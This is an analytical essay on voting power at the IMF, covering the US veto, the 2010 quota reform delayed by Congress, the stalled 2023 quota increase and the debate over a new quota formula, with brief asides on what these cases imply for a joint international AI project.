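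Leech's earlier calculations, which use votes from 1999, show how much harder the 85 percent threshold makes it to act. Half of all coalitions win under a simple majority, but only about one in 80,000 wins at 85 percent. The higher threshold reduces American power to initiate action from 76 percent to almost nothing, and Leech concludes that the United States would have more influence if the Fund decided everything by simple majority. That conclusion supports Keynes, but it assumes that the United States wants to change the Fund as much as it wants to protect it. A country that largely designed the institution might sensibly care more about protecting it.

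The figure of one in 80,000 is also far from the Fund's actual record. In April 2008 the governors voted on a package of changes to quotas and votes, and 175 of the 185 members, with 93 percent of the votes, were in favour (IMF 2008). Three voted against, two abstained and five did not vote. Governments negotiate a proposal until enough of them can accept it, rather than voting at random. Leech accepts that power indices leave out what governments want. He says they were never meant to predict behaviour, and defends them as a tool for designing voting rules, which have to work for disputes that nobody can yet foresee.

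Some researchers have tried to account for more of the politics when measuring voting power. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) assumes that only the winning coalitions with the fewest members will form, because each partner then gets a larger share of the gains. It treats these coalitions as equally likely and divides power equally among the members of each.

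Without any information about alliances, this assumption gives a strange result for the Board of Governors. On current votes, the smallest possible majority has nine members, and the only nine that together have enough votes are the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, India and Russia. These nine are very unlikely to form an alliance, yet each would have a ninth of the power and the other 182 members would have none.

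Mascareñas-Pazos and her co-authors therefore add groups of members that already tend to work together. The groups bargain with one another as blocs and then divide the resulting power among their members. In the four-member example, if B and C always voted together, their 60 votes would settle every ordinary decision, and D's share of the power would fall from a third to zero. Mascareñas-Pazos and her co-authors applied their index to the Fund as it stood in March 2025 and found that alliances significantly changed the distribution of power.

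The results depend heavily on which alliances a researcher assumes. Petróczy describes a 2008 study by Aleskerov and colleagues that accounted for regional and political ties. In that study, the group of countries led by the Netherlands had more power than the United States at the 85 percent threshold.

### Who else could block together

Any group of members with more than 15 percent of the votes can block the same decisions that the United States can block alone. According to the current votes in Petróczy's appendix, the 27 members of the European Union together have 25.5 percent, far more than the United States. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands have 16.0 percent, which would be enough without the other members.

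The five countries in the BRICS group until 2023 (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have 14.1 percent of the votes, just short of the 15 percent threshold. Adding Indonesia, which joined in 2025, would take them past it by about 5,000 votes. With the four other members, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, the ten have 16.8 percent, slightly more than the United States.

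| Group | Voting share | Enough to block at 85%? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, 27 members | 25.5% | Yes |
| BRICS, original five | 14.1% | No |
| BRICS, ten members | 16.8% | Yes |
| United States | 16.5% | Yes |

A collective veto is much less dependable than a national one like that of the United States, whose vote nobody can split. The ten BRICS countries have a veto only when Brazil, Russia, India and China all vote together, because without any one of the four they drop below 15 percent. The United States therefore needs to persuade only one of the four to defeat the veto. India and China are rivals with a disputed border, and a quota change that favours one may do little for the other.

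The European Union's members together have more than enough votes for a veto, but they are not organised to cast them together. On the Executive Board, many of them share a director with countries outside the Union. In 2017, according to an IMF list, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Luxembourg were in a constituency with Armenia, Georgia and Israel, among others. A director cannot split a constituency's votes, so the Union could not simply add up its members' votes on the Board. This obstacle does not apply to quota changes, which go to the Board of Governors, where each country votes for itself. The governments would still have to agree, and the larger ones might not want to give up a separate national voice.

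A veto is of limited use to rising powers because it can only stop a change, and they need a change to gain votes. If the BRICS countries blocked a quota increase because it gave them too little, the shares they objected to would stay the same. Their veto would be useful mainly as a bargaining tool when other members badly wanted the Fund to have more money. By contrast, a deadlock suits the United States whenever it is content with the present distribution.

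### Bargaining without a vote

Leech reports that the Fund's directors avoid contested votes to prevent confrontation, and the chair of a governors' meeting can judge the general view without counting votes. If the Fund rarely votes, voting shares and vetoes may seem to matter little.

But the IMF's *By-Laws* require the chair to hold a formal vote if any governor asks for one, and members can estimate the result in advance. Leech argues that these numbers limit the bargaining, and that members seldom need a vote because they already know how strong each of them is. He compares the Fund to a company whose large shareholders influence the managers even though they rarely vote them down. Formal votes are also less rare on the largest questions, as the 2008 ballot shows.

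Leech's argument is persuasive for the veto, because there is no reason to spend months on a quota proposal that the United States has said it will oppose. The argument is less conclusive for ordinary decisions. The United States has the world's largest economy and the Fund's headquarters are in Washington, so it would probably have a great deal of influence at the Fund even with fewer votes.

*Controlling Institutions* (2011), by the political scientist Randall Stone, centres on this kind of influence. In his account, the Fund follows its formal rules in ordinary times, and smaller members have a real say in its decisions. When the United States thinks a vital interest is at stake, it bypasses those rules and works informally through the Fund's management and staff. Other members tolerate this because the Fund would be worth much less to them without the United States. The United States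 has reason to hold back most of the time, because other members would lose interest in an institution it constantly overrode.

Loans are a good place to look for informal influence because the American veto does not cover them. The staff also negotiate a loan's terms with the borrower before the directors decide on it, so a government that can influence the staff may not need to win a vote. Stone found that the United States intervened mainly on behalf of borrowers that were important to it. Druschke and Nievas found that allies of the G7 receive more IMF lending, which fits this account but would also fit a simpler explanation, that the G7 directors find a few partners and outvote everyone else.

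If Stone is right, the United States could give up some of its voting share without losing much of its influence over loans. A rising power that gained that share would have more weight in formal votes but would not gain the United States' level of access to the staff.

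## The 2010 reform and the five-year wait for the US Congress

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double quotas and to give China, India, Brazil and other fast-growing economies a larger share of them. The American government had pressed for the deal, which left its veto intact. The new shares took effect only in 2016, because American law required the consent of Congress, and Congress withheld it for five years.

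### The smaller reform of 2008

Members began to realign quota shares in 2006. Many thought the existing shares understated the importance of emerging economies, and the IMF's *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas* (2010) notes a widespread view that this dissatisfaction was undermining the Fund's effectiveness and legitimacy. A larger package in April 2008 introduced the present quota formula and moved almost 5 percentage points of quota share between members. According to the IMF (2011), it also gave 54 countries quota increases totalling SDR 20.8 billion and almost tripled basic votes.

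The change to basic votes required an amendment to the IMF's treaty. The US Congress authorised acceptance in June 2009, according to the U.S. Code's *Acceptance of amendments to Articles of Agreement of Fund* (2009). A year later, IMF staff reported that 78 countries had accepted the amendment, well short of the three fifths of members required. The amendment took effect in March 2011, almost three years after the governors' vote. The United States was not the main cause of the delay.

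Congress approved the 2008 reform as part of a spending bill that also paid for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The bill included the $8 billion increase in the American quota that President Barack Obama had requested, and a $100 billion increase in the American credit line to the Fund. Jim DeMint, a Republican senator, tried to strip out the IMF money and lost by 64 votes to 30 (Broz 2011, *The United States Congress and IMF financing, 1944–2009*).

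### What members agreed in 2010

Finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on the outline of a bigger reform in Gyeongju, South Korea, in October 2010. The IMF's governors finished voting on it on 15 December. The IMF (2010) reported that governors with 95.32 percent of the votes were in favour, a share they could not have reached without the United States.

The reform had four main parts:

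- Total quotas would double, from SDR 238.4 billion to SDR 476.8 billion.
- More than 6 percentage points of quota share would move to "dynamic" emerging and developing countries, broadly those whose economies had outgrown their quotas.
- Members would elect all 24 directors on the Executive Board. Until then, the five members with the largest quotas had each appointed one.
- Advanced European countries would give up two of their seats on the Board.

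Doubling the quotas replaced temporary money with permanent money. It did not double the amount the Fund could lend, because members would reduce their credit lines as their quotas rose. It also made the realignment possible, because shares could shift without cutting any member's quota. Saudi Arabia's quota was to rise from about SDR 7 billion to SDR 10 billion even though its share would fall by more than a quarter.

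The IMF's *Illustration of Proposed Quota and Voting Shares* (2010) gives the shares before the first changes in 2006, after the 2008 reform and under the 2010 package.

| | Quota share before 2006 | After 2008 reform | Under 2010 package | Voting share before 2006 | After 2008 reform | Under 2010 package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.38% | 17.67% | 17.41% | 17.02% | 16.73% | 16.48% |
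| China | 2.98% | 4.00% | 6.39% | 2.93% | 3.81% | 6.07% |
| Japan | 6.23% | 6.56% | 6.46% | 6.11% | 6.23% | 6.14% |
| India | 1.95% | 2.44% | 2.75% | 1.92% | 2.34% | 2.63% |
| Brazil | 1.42% | 1.78% | 2.32% | 1.40% | 1.71% | 2.22% |
| Germany | 6.09% | 6.11% | 5.59% | 5.97% | 5.80% | 5.31% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.27% | 2.93% | 2.10% | 3.21% | 2.80% | 2.01% |

China gained the most. Its quota would rise from sixth largest to third, though its share would remain below its calculated quota share of 7.92 percent. India and Brazil ended up slightly above their calculated quota shares because part of the allocation followed GDP alone. Across the whole membership, the package closed about 56 percent of the gap between actual and calculated quota shares.

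Less than half of the shift of 6 percentage points was to come from advanced economies, whose quota share was to fall by 2.8 points, from 60.5 to 57.7 percent. The rest came from other developing countries. Venezuela's quota share, for instance, fell from 1.12 to 0.78 percent, and South Africa's from 0.78 to 0.64 percent. Members protected the shares of the poorest countries, so the developing countries that lost share were mostly oil exporters and middle-income countries whose quotas were large relative to their economies.

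The United States gave up about a quarter of a percentage point of its voting share, which was already smaller than its share of world GDP. The Congressional Research Service put that GDP share at 22.4 percent in 2013 and explained that the United States had let its quota share fall over the years partly to make room for emerging economies.

### The European seats

The change to an all-elected Board solved a problem between Britain and France. They held identical quotas, and China's rise to third place would have left them tied for fifth, with only one appointed seat between them. Wade and Vestergaard (2015), in *Why is the IMF at an impasse*, explain that neither country would let the other get ahead, so members abolished appointed seats. Elected directors, unlike appointed ones, can represent several countries, so the change would also make it easier for large European countries to share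 a seat later.

Europe's promise to give up two seats did not depend on Congress, because countries choose their own constituencies. In November 2012 Belgium and the Netherlands merged their seats, and Austria later planned to take turns with Turkey, the Czech Republic and Hungary. Wade and Vestergaard put the total given up by 2015 at one and two-thirds seats. Much of the gain went to eastern European countries that the Fund classified as emerging markets, so Asia, Africa and Latin America gained little. *Governance Reform of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (Nordquist and Christoph, 2024) still describes the reduction in western European seats as unfinished.

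### Why the reform needed an act of Congress

The governors' vote in December 2010 approved the new quotas but did not bring them into effect. That required several further steps:

1. Members with at least 70 percent of all quotas had to consent to their own increases.
2. The amendment creating an all-elected Board also had to be in force. Three fifths of the members (113 of 188), with 85 percent of the votes, had to accept it, so the United States, with about 16.75 percent, could block it.
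3. Under the U.S. Congress' *Bretton Woods Agreements Act* (2012), neither the president nor any agency may accept an amendment to the IMF's treaty, or consent to a change in the American quota, "unless Congress by law authorizes such action".
4. Congress would probably also have to appropriate money for the larger quota.

By March 2015, members with 80.17 percent of quotas had consented to their increases, more than the 70 percent required. 146 members had accepted the amendment, but they held only 77.07 percent of the votes, too few for it to take effect. American acceptance would have brought the total to almost 94 percent. The quota increases were therefore delayed by an amendment to how directors were chosen, which had no necessary connection with how many votes each country had.

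According to Wade and Vestergaard, the American government had insisted on that connection mainly to protect its veto. If every other member had taken up its increase while Congress was still deciding, the American quota of about SDR 42 billion would have fallen to 9.7 percent of a total of about SDR 436 billion. The connection also let the United States punish the Europeans if they kept their seats, by holding back money that the Fund might need during the euro crisis. Wade and Vestergaard's account draws on five days of interviews with IMF staff and directors, described in the Bretton Woods Project's *Impasse at the IMF* (2015), a shorter version of their article.

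The US executive branch could have agreed to a narrower reform without Congress. Broz notes that it can support a new quota formula, or extra quotas for selected countries, on its own authority, even if the American voting share falls. Congress had to approve the 2010 package because it increased the American quota and amended the treaty.

### Congress from 2011 to 2015

Republicans won control of the House of Representatives in November 2010, a month before the governors' vote. In 2011 some members of Congress wanted to take back money that the United States had already promised the Fund. Twenty-six Republican senators sponsored a bill, the "No More IMF Bailouts Act", which would have cut American loans to the Fund and prevented an increase in the American quota (Connell and Shin 2023, *Capitol Controls*). The Senate never voted on it.

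The Obama administration moved slowly. It asked Congress to draft legislation but did not include the reform in a formal budget request until 2013, after the members' October 2012 target for bringing the reform into force had passed. *Pressure Grows on Washington to Pass IMF Governance Reforms*, a March 2013 report by the news agency IPS, described a plan to move about $65 billion from the American credit line into the quota, so that the larger quota would need no new money. A Treasury spokesperson said the department was working with Congress to pass the legislation as soon as possible.

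Congress turned down the reform in early 2014. *IMF Reform and Isolationism in Congress* (2014), an essay reposted on an economics blog that February, called the decision careless and argued that nobody had asked the United States to contribute more money or give up voting power. This was nearly right, since the reform would reduce the US share of votes by a quarter of a percentage point.

The reform got a second chance that spring, when Ukraine was in crisis and negotiating a $17 billion loan from the Fund. Senators added the reform to a bill to help Ukraine, but Congress removed it before passing the bill. American supporters had presented the reform as a way to strengthen US leadership. The Bretton Woods Project's *Developing countries seek new path for fund governance reform* (2014) observed that developing countries saw the reform's purpose quite differently.

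Other members were losing patience, and in April 2014 the Fund's ministerial committee gave Congress until the end of the year to approve the reform, after which it would ask the IMF for other options. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the reform had divided Republicans and that their leaders wanted major concessions from the White House for passing it. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Singapore's deputy prime minister, warned of "disruptive change" if the reform failed, and China and other emerging economies were already exploring a rival fund. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, noted that US allies such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea had ratified the reform.

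In December 2014 Congress passed its main spending bill for the following year without the IMF reform. Christine Lagarde, the Fund's managing director, asked the staff to prepare alternatives that would not need congressional approval. According to the IMF (2015), the Executive Board proposed the next month that the governors express "deep regret" at the delay and agree on interim steps by the end of June.

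Members considered two main alternatives, but neither made much progress. The first was to separate the quota increase from the change to the Board so that the increase could take effect at once. The United States would have had to agree to this and would have lost its veto until Congress acted. The other members could have promised not to hold votes in the meantime on decisions that required an 85 percent majority, but many directors and staff told Wade and Vestergaard that the United States would never rely on such a promise. The second alternative was a much smaller quota increase, of perhaps 20 percent, that would go mainly to a few emerging economies and keep the American share above 15 percent. Some directors feared that Congress would treat this as a reason to drop the full reform.

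The House's foreign affairs spending bill for 2016 again left out money for the Fund, according to a summary of the U.S. Congress' *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2016*. But in December 2015 congressional leaders and the administration agreed to include the reform in a $1.1 trillion bill to fund the government. The bill became law on 18 December, five years and three days after the governors' vote closed. The law authorised the United States to accept the amendment and, according to the U.S. Code's *Quota increase*, to increase its quota by SDR 40.87 billion. The amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, after which members could begin to pay for their larger quotas.

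### The objections and the price

Opponents in Congress objected to the cost, although the reform did not increase the total the United States had promised the Fund. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015) shows the American quota rising from $58.5 billion to $115.2 billion and the American credit line to the Fund falling from $95.9 billion to $39.1 billion, which kept the total at about $154 billion. Moving money from the credit line to the quota could still affect the federal budget, because in 2009 Congress had begun to set money aside against possible losses on new commitments to the Fund, appropriating $5 billion that year to cover about $108 billion.

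A more substantial objection concerned control of the money. The Fund could use the credit lines only if lenders with 85 percent of the commitments agreed, which gave the United States a veto. It could lend quota money with a simple majority on the Executive Board. The reform therefore moved about $57 billion from credit lines, where the United States could block lending, to quotas, where it could be outvoted. This was arguably a bigger loss of control than the drop of a quarter of a percentage point in its voting share.

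Many Republicans also disliked the Fund's large loans to Europe. In 2010 the Fund had created a "systemic exemption" for Greece. It allowed the Fund to make a very large loan to a country that might be unable to repay its debts, if refusing the loan could destabilise other countries. The Congressional Research Service thought the loans to Greece, Portugal and Ireland would probably not have been justified without the exemption. Opponents asked why American taxpayers should help Europeans, who they said were rich enough to help themselves.

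Some opponents doubted that emerging economies shared the values of the existing financial institutions, and feared that giving these countries more votes would lead the Fund to adopt policies that advanced economies liked less.

Congress attached several conditions to its approval in 2015. Before the money could move into the quota, the Treasury had to certify that it had taken all necessary steps to seek an end to the systemic exemption. The American director had to consult Congress before approving very large loans, and the Treasury had to submit an analysis of whether the borrower could repay. The remaining American credit line would expire in December 2022 unless Congress renewed it. Congress also required regular reports on the Fund's work.

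The Council on Foreign Relations' *IMF Reform Moves Forward* (2015), a think-tank post by a supporter of the exemption, called its loss a small concession and credited the economist John Taylor with the idea of trading it for the reform. The concession was small partly because IMF staff already wanted to end the exemption. None of the conditions changed any country's quota, votes or seat on the Board.

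### Was the United States protecting its power?

The delay has two plausible explanations. The United States may have been protecting its power in the Fund from rising economies, or a domestic political dispute may have held up a deal that the US administration wanted and that required the country to give up very little.

The strongest evidence for the first explanation is that American negotiators tied the quota increase to the Board amendment. They made every other country wait for Congress so that the United States could not lose its veto, even briefly. The US government also said nothing about proposals to separate the two parts, while directors and staff assumed it would refuse. Some opponents in Congress openly did not want emerging economies to have more influence. Each year of delay left China with about 3.8 percent of the votes, although it produced 12.7 percent of world GDP.

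But the link protected the veto, which the 2010 package did not threaten. If the American government had wanted to keep the old shares, it could have refused to agree to new ones. Instead, according to Wade and Vestergaard, it took the lead in persuading reluctant Europeans to accept the deal. It later gave Congress concessions to get the deal passed. The delay drew repeated criticism from China, India and others at international meetings, so it would have been odd for the government to use Congress as an excuse for breaking a promise, even though the administration's slow start might suggest this.

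The terms Congress set also suggest that limiting China's influence was not its main concern. The final law accepted all the new quota shares unchanged, and its conditions concerned loans to indebted countries, American money and reports to Congress. Members who mainly wanted to limit China's influence could have demanded a smaller increase in its quota or asked the administration to renegotiate the shares.

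Research on earlier votes also supports the domestic explanation. Broz analysed congressional votes on IMF funding from 1945 to 2009 and found that ideology had the strongest influence. Among Republicans, a member one standard deviation further to the right was 31 percentage points less likely to support the funding, and among Democrats the difference was 24 points. Conservatives opposed the funding long before China's rise in the Fund, and they tended to regard IMF loans as bailouts that protected investors and governments from their own mistakes.

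Support in the House fell from 95 percent in 1945 to 46 percent in April 1998, when the House rejected a motion that would have helped provide $18 billion during the Asian financial crisis. Support in the Senate did not decline in the same way. Broz attributes the difference to senators' larger and more varied constituencies. In states with only one House member, who represents the same voters as the state's senators, House members and senators voted much alike. The pattern fits what happened in 2014, when the Senate's bill for Ukraine included the IMF reform but the final law did not.

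Local interests matter too. In *Congressional Politics of Financing the International Monetary Fund*, Broz and Hawes (2006) argue that members of Congress are more likely to support the Fund if they receive more campaign money from banks that lend abroad, or if more of their constituents are highly skilled workers. Connell and Shin found that Democrats who opposed immigration were more supportive when their districts had many foreign-born residents, perhaps because they expected IMF loans to reduce migration. Neither pattern has much to do with how votes are divided within the Fund.

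These studies do not include votes from 2011 to 2015, and Broz left out votes on large bills that combined IMF provisions with other spending, like the one that eventually passed the 2010 reform. They show where opposition in Congress usually came from, but cannot establish why particular leaders held back the reform in 2014.

By comparison, Congress approved the 2008 reform within fourteen months of the governors' vote. The same president had asked it to approve a larger American quota and an amendment that helped poorer countries. The reforms of 2006 and 2008 together reduced the US voting share by 0.3 percentage points, slightly more than the 2010 package would. By 2011, however, Republicans controlled the House and the Fund had made its large loans to Europe, and both changes made the Fund harder to defend in Congress.

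Domestic politics therefore better explains the length of the delay. Much of it may have been due to neglect. The Center for Global Development's *For the IMF Package in the Omnibus Budget, a Sigh of Relief* (2015), a blog post from a Washington think tank, blames "congressional indifference", and Wade and Vestergaard add that the Treasury gave the matter little priority. The Fund hardly mattered to American voters, so members of Congress lost little by ignoring it and could ask for major concessions in return for their support.

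A domestic dispute in one country could stop the reform for everyone because of the desire to protect American power. Without the link, the new quotas could have taken effect once members holding 70 percent of quotas had consented, and China would have had its larger share years earlier.

A rising power negotiating to join an AI project could face the same problem even if the leading country's government sincerely intended to share votes later. It could ask that the founding treaty include the future changes, or a formula for making them, so that legislatures would approve them at the start. It could also ask for a date after which no single member could delay new shares. The leading country might well refuse the second request, as the United States did when it insisted that the Fund's new quotas not take effect until Congress approved them.

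## Quota increases that leave voting shares unchanged

The 2010 reform was the last to change how the IMF divides its votes. Members have completed two general reviews of quotas since then. One ended without an increase, and the other ended in December 2023 with a 50 percent increase for every member, which would leave each member's share unchanged. By October 2026 that increase had not taken effect because the US Congress had not approved it.

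### More money, same votes

An equal-proportion increase raises every quota by the same percentage. A realignment moves quota shares from some members to others.

Suppose a fund has three members, A, B and C, with quotas of 50, 40 and 10. Each member has one vote per unit of quota, and there are no basic votes. Changing quotas requires 85 percent of the votes. C's economy has grown quickly, and the fund wants to raise 50 more units of money.

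| | Share now | Quota after equal-proportion increase | Share | Quota after realignment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75 | 50% | 65 | 43.3% |
| B | 40% | 60 | 40% | 50 | 33.3% |
| C | 10% | 15 | 10% | 35 | 23.3% |

Both plans raise the same amount. Under the equal-proportion increase, C pays in 5 more units and gets 5 more votes, but total votes also grow by half, so C's voting share stays the same. The same holds at the IMF because basic votes are a fixed percentage of total votes and grow along with quotas.

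No member's quota falls under the realignment, but shares always sum to 100 percent, so C's gain of 13.3 points has to come from the shares of A and B. Each of them holds more than 15 percent of the votes, enough to block the realignment, and has an extra reason to do so because C would gain a veto of its own. With only 10 percent of the votes, C cannot block an equal-proportion increase until the others agree to a realignment.

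Members that need money but disagree about shares tend to settle on an equal-proportion increase. A joint AI project that needed a second round of funding for chips would have the same easy option. If every member added half of its original contribution, a country that joined with 10 percent of the votes would still have 10 percent.

### The increase of December 2023

The review that followed the 2010 reform ended in early 2020 with no quota increase, after the United States opposed a redistribution that most members supported. The Fund continued to rely heavily on borrowed money. By October 2023, quotas provided only 44 percent of what it could lend, according to the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023).

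The next review was meant to reduce that reliance. After the Executive Board discussed it in six special meetings between 2021 and 2023, the staff proposed raising all quotas by 50 percent, from about SDR 477 billion to SDR 715.7 billion. The Fund's lending capacity would not increase, because it would also shrink the New Arrangements to Borrow and let its bilateral loans from members expire. Quotas would then supply about two thirds of that capacity. The staff chose to raise every quota by the same percentage because members still disagreed significantly about the quota formula and how far to realign shares.

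The Fund acknowledged that many members would have supported a realignment alongside the increase, according to Context.ph, a Philippine news site. The governors instead asked for "possible approaches" to a realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025.

Governors with 92.86 percent of the votes supported the resolution, so the United States must have been among them. The total does not show how China or India voted, since the missing 7.14 percent is larger than either country's voting share. But by October 2025 both had consented to their own increases, as had Brazil, Russia and South Africa. China stressed full ratification of the increase in its statement at the Fund's annual meetings in October 2024, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2024).

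One reason underweighted countries would hurry to pay for an increase that gives them no larger share may be that it can replace money they have already agreed to lend the Fund. China has a bilateral agreement to lend SDR 15.56 billion, which carries no votes. Its quota would rise by about SDR 15.2 billion and the bilateral loan would end, so China would replace a loan with a subscription of almost the same size, at little extra cost. It would receive about 150,000 more votes, but its voting share would stay at 6.1 percent because everyone else's votes would also rise by half.

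Emerging economies also gain a little control over lending, because the United States can block the use of the New Arrangements to Borrow but not lending from quota money alone. The governors had tied the promised realignment to the next review, so this one had to be finished first.

### Waiting for Congress again

No member's quota increases until members holding 85 percent of all quotas have consented to their own increases. The United States holds 17.4 percent, so the increases cannot take effect without its consent. Lenders holding 90 percent of the commitments under the New Arrangements to Borrow must also agree to reduce those commitments, and by late October 2025 lenders holding only 83.9 percent had agreed.

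The 2010 package required consent from members with only 70 percent of quotas and relied on a linked treaty amendment to protect the American veto. The 2023 increase protected the veto with a higher consent threshold and needed no amendment. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had consented, as the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) records. That would have met the 70 percent threshold of 2010. If only those members had received their increases, the American quota share would have fallen to about 12.8 percent, too small for a veto.

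Besides the United States, 58 countries had yet to consent, including Italy, Mexico and Argentina. Even if all 58 had consented, the increase could not have taken effect until the United States did too.

The original deadline for consent was 15 November 2024. Two weeks before it, 42 members with 36.65 percent of quotas had consented, according to the IMF, and the Board extended the deadline by six months. It extended the deadline again in May 2025 and November 2025. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) reports a fourth extension, to 15 November 2026. That date has passed, and as of early December no fifth extension was known. The Board can grant one by a majority of the votes cast, and nothing in its record suggests that it would let the increase lapse.

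Both the Biden and Trump administrations have supported the increase, but Congress left it out of the Treasury spending bill that passed in early March 2026. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters that April that some Republicans think the deal favours China, because members promised to revise quotas later in favour of large emerging economies. President Trump's budget request for the following year included the increase again, in an appendix. Kristalina Georgieva, the Fund's managing director, was optimistic that Congress would approve it in 2026.

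In June 2026 French Hill, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for the Fund, offered a way to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Hill (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed letting the United States consent to SDR 41.5 billion of additional quota, exactly half of what it has now. The permission would count only if Congress also appropriated the money. Several conditions came with it:

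- For ten years the United States would oppose any increase in the renminbi's weight in the SDR basket, unless the Treasury reported that China had met tests on its currency policy and its treatment of indebted countries.
- The Treasury could support new SDRs without further approval only up to half the American quota in any eight years, and would have to consult Congress 180 days ahead instead of 90.
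- About SDR 9.2 billion of the American credit line to the Fund would expire once the larger quota took effect.

The last condition complicates the common argument that the increase would, as Lawder wrote in a separate Reuters report, "largely transfer" American money from the credit line to the quota with no budgetary outlay. On the amendment's figures, the quota would grow by over four times as much as the credit line would shrink. The total American commitment would therefore rise by about SDR 32 billion, whereas the 2010 reform left it roughly unchanged. A quota subscription may still require no outlay, since the Treasury counts it as an asset, but a sceptical member of Congress could fairly object that the commitment is larger.

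Hill's amendment had not become law by 14 October 2026. In a statement that day, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he was still "working to secure congressional approval", according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). He also thought the Fund already had enough resources, a view that is unlikely to have added to the pressure on Congress.

The Fund has coped because most of its bilateral lenders agreed to keep their loans available until the quota increase takes effect. But of the 36 that had agreed by October 2025, 29 have extensions that expire by the end of 2027. The Fund's lending capacity fell temporarily by about 2 percent because some countries had not yet agreed.

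This second delay is evidence about what caused the first. An increase that shifts no votes has also stalled in Congress, as one would expect if the main obstacle is reluctance to deal with the Fund and its money. But rivalry with China plays a larger part than it did in 2015. Congress's conditions then were not about China, whereas Hill's are partly aimed at the renminbi. Some Republicans also object to the 2023 deal because of a promise that has not yet given China any additional votes.

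### How large the gap is

The gap between a country's quota share and its economic weight depends on how one measures the economy. The GDP figures below are rounded estimates for 2025. The last column blends the two GDP measures as the current quota formula does.

| | Quota share held | Share of world GDP, market rates | Share of world GDP, purchasing power parity | Formula's blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
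| United States | 17.4% | 26% | 15% | 22% |
| China | 6.4% | 17% | 20% | 18% |
| Japan | 6.5% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| India | 2.8% | 3.5% | 8% | 5% |
| Emerging and developing economies together | 42.3% | 40% | 60% | 48% |

China is heavily underweighted on every measure. Blended GDP makes up half of the present formula and alone gives China a score of about 9 percent, which is more than its actual quota share. China also accounts for about a tenth of the world's openness and a fifth of its reserves, which add roughly 4 points. Its score is therefore about 13 percent before counting variability, and the formula's final adjustment would reduce this only slightly. So its calculated quota share is probably about twice its actual one. When members agreed on the 2010 package, the gap between the two was only 1.5 points.

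Whether emerging and developing economies as a group are underrepresented depends on how GDP is measured. They hold 42.3 percent of quotas, which is slightly more than their share of world GDP at market exchange rates but nearly 18 percentage points less than their share at purchasing power parity.

Without China, the group holds about 36 percent of quotas and produces about 23 percent of world GDP at market rates, or 40 percent at purchasing power parity. A formula based only on GDP at market rates would shift quota share from most of these countries, mainly to China and the United States. Many developing countries could lose in a realignment, as Venezuela and South Africa did in 2010, but the usual description of the dispute as rising economies against rich ones leaves them out.

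### From a realignment to a set of principles

In 2023 the IMF's governors set a deadline of June 2025 for developing approaches to realigning quota shares. In October 2024 the Fund's ministerial committee still acknowledged the "urgency and importance" of realignment, in a statement reproduced by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publication service.

Six months later the committee's chair, the Saudi finance minister Mohammed Aljadaan, announced the Diriyah Declaration. It called for progress in stages, starting with general principles (Aljadaan 2025, *Chair's Statement*), which were due by spring 2026. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) reasonably called this a downgrade as well as a delay, since members had earlier promised options for moving votes and now promised only rules for discussing them. By October 2025 the committee had also softened its language. In its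 statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Finance (2025), it recognised what a realignment "should aim at" and no longer mentioned urgency in that sentence.

The treaty calls for a general review at least every five years, so the next one was due by 15 December 2025. Members were still working on the principles when that date passed.

The Executive Board considered eight Diriyah Guiding Principles in April 2026, and the ministerial committee endorsed them that month. The fifth principle includes a commitment, sought by countries that want a realignment, that changes in quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, reduce "representation gaps" and happen in a regular and timely manner (IMF 2026). For countries with shares to lose, it also includes a commitment to avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The poorest members' shares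 remain protected.

The principles set no date or formula and give no figure for what counts as excessive. China gained about 2.4 percentage points of quota share from the 2010 package. If members treated that as the most any country should gain at once, China would need three reviews to close a gap of 6 or 7 points and reach the share that its economy justifies today. With one review every five years and no delays in any legislature, that would take about fifteen years.

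Another principle requires all members to carry out agreed reforms "in a timely manner". This applied mainly to the United States. According to the IMF's report of the April meeting, the committee again hoped to complete approvals for the 2023 increase "with no further delay", the phrase it had used six months earlier.

### The argument over a new formula

Members have agreed to develop a new quota formula but have not agreed on what is wrong with the old one. In 2013 they reaffirmed four principles behind the 2008 formula: it should be simple and transparent, fit the several purposes of a quota, give results that most members can accept, and use data that are timely and widely available. The preamble to the Diriyah principles acknowledges that views now differ on whether the formula meets these four principles. The third is difficult to meet because any formula that closes China's gap will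 be unwelcome to some members.

The American position is the most explicit. In April 2026 Bessent wrote that any realignment "must be underpinned by a new quota formula" and that shares should reflect members' positions in the world economy. Lawder noted that the statement gave no details of the formula. Taken literally, Bessent's standard would give China a much larger share. It would also favour the United States if the formula relied mainly on GDP at market exchange rates.

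European countries have more to lose from a formula based on GDP, and their governments have generally defended openness as a variable. Trade between members of the European Union counts as international, so openness makes a country like Belgium or the Netherlands look much larger than its GDP does. Dropping openness from the formula would probably reduce their calculated shares substantially.

For India, the weight given to purchasing power parity matters most, because its share of world GDP is more than twice as large on that measure as at market exchange rates. Many poorer countries also benefit from it. China does well under almost any formula, so the timing of a realignment probably matters more to it than the choice of variables. Brazil argued for change in general terms when it chaired the G20 in 2024. A note from its presidency's G20 Brazil Finance Track linked the Fund's legitimacy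 to its ability to serve its members and cited the G20's repeated calls for realignment.

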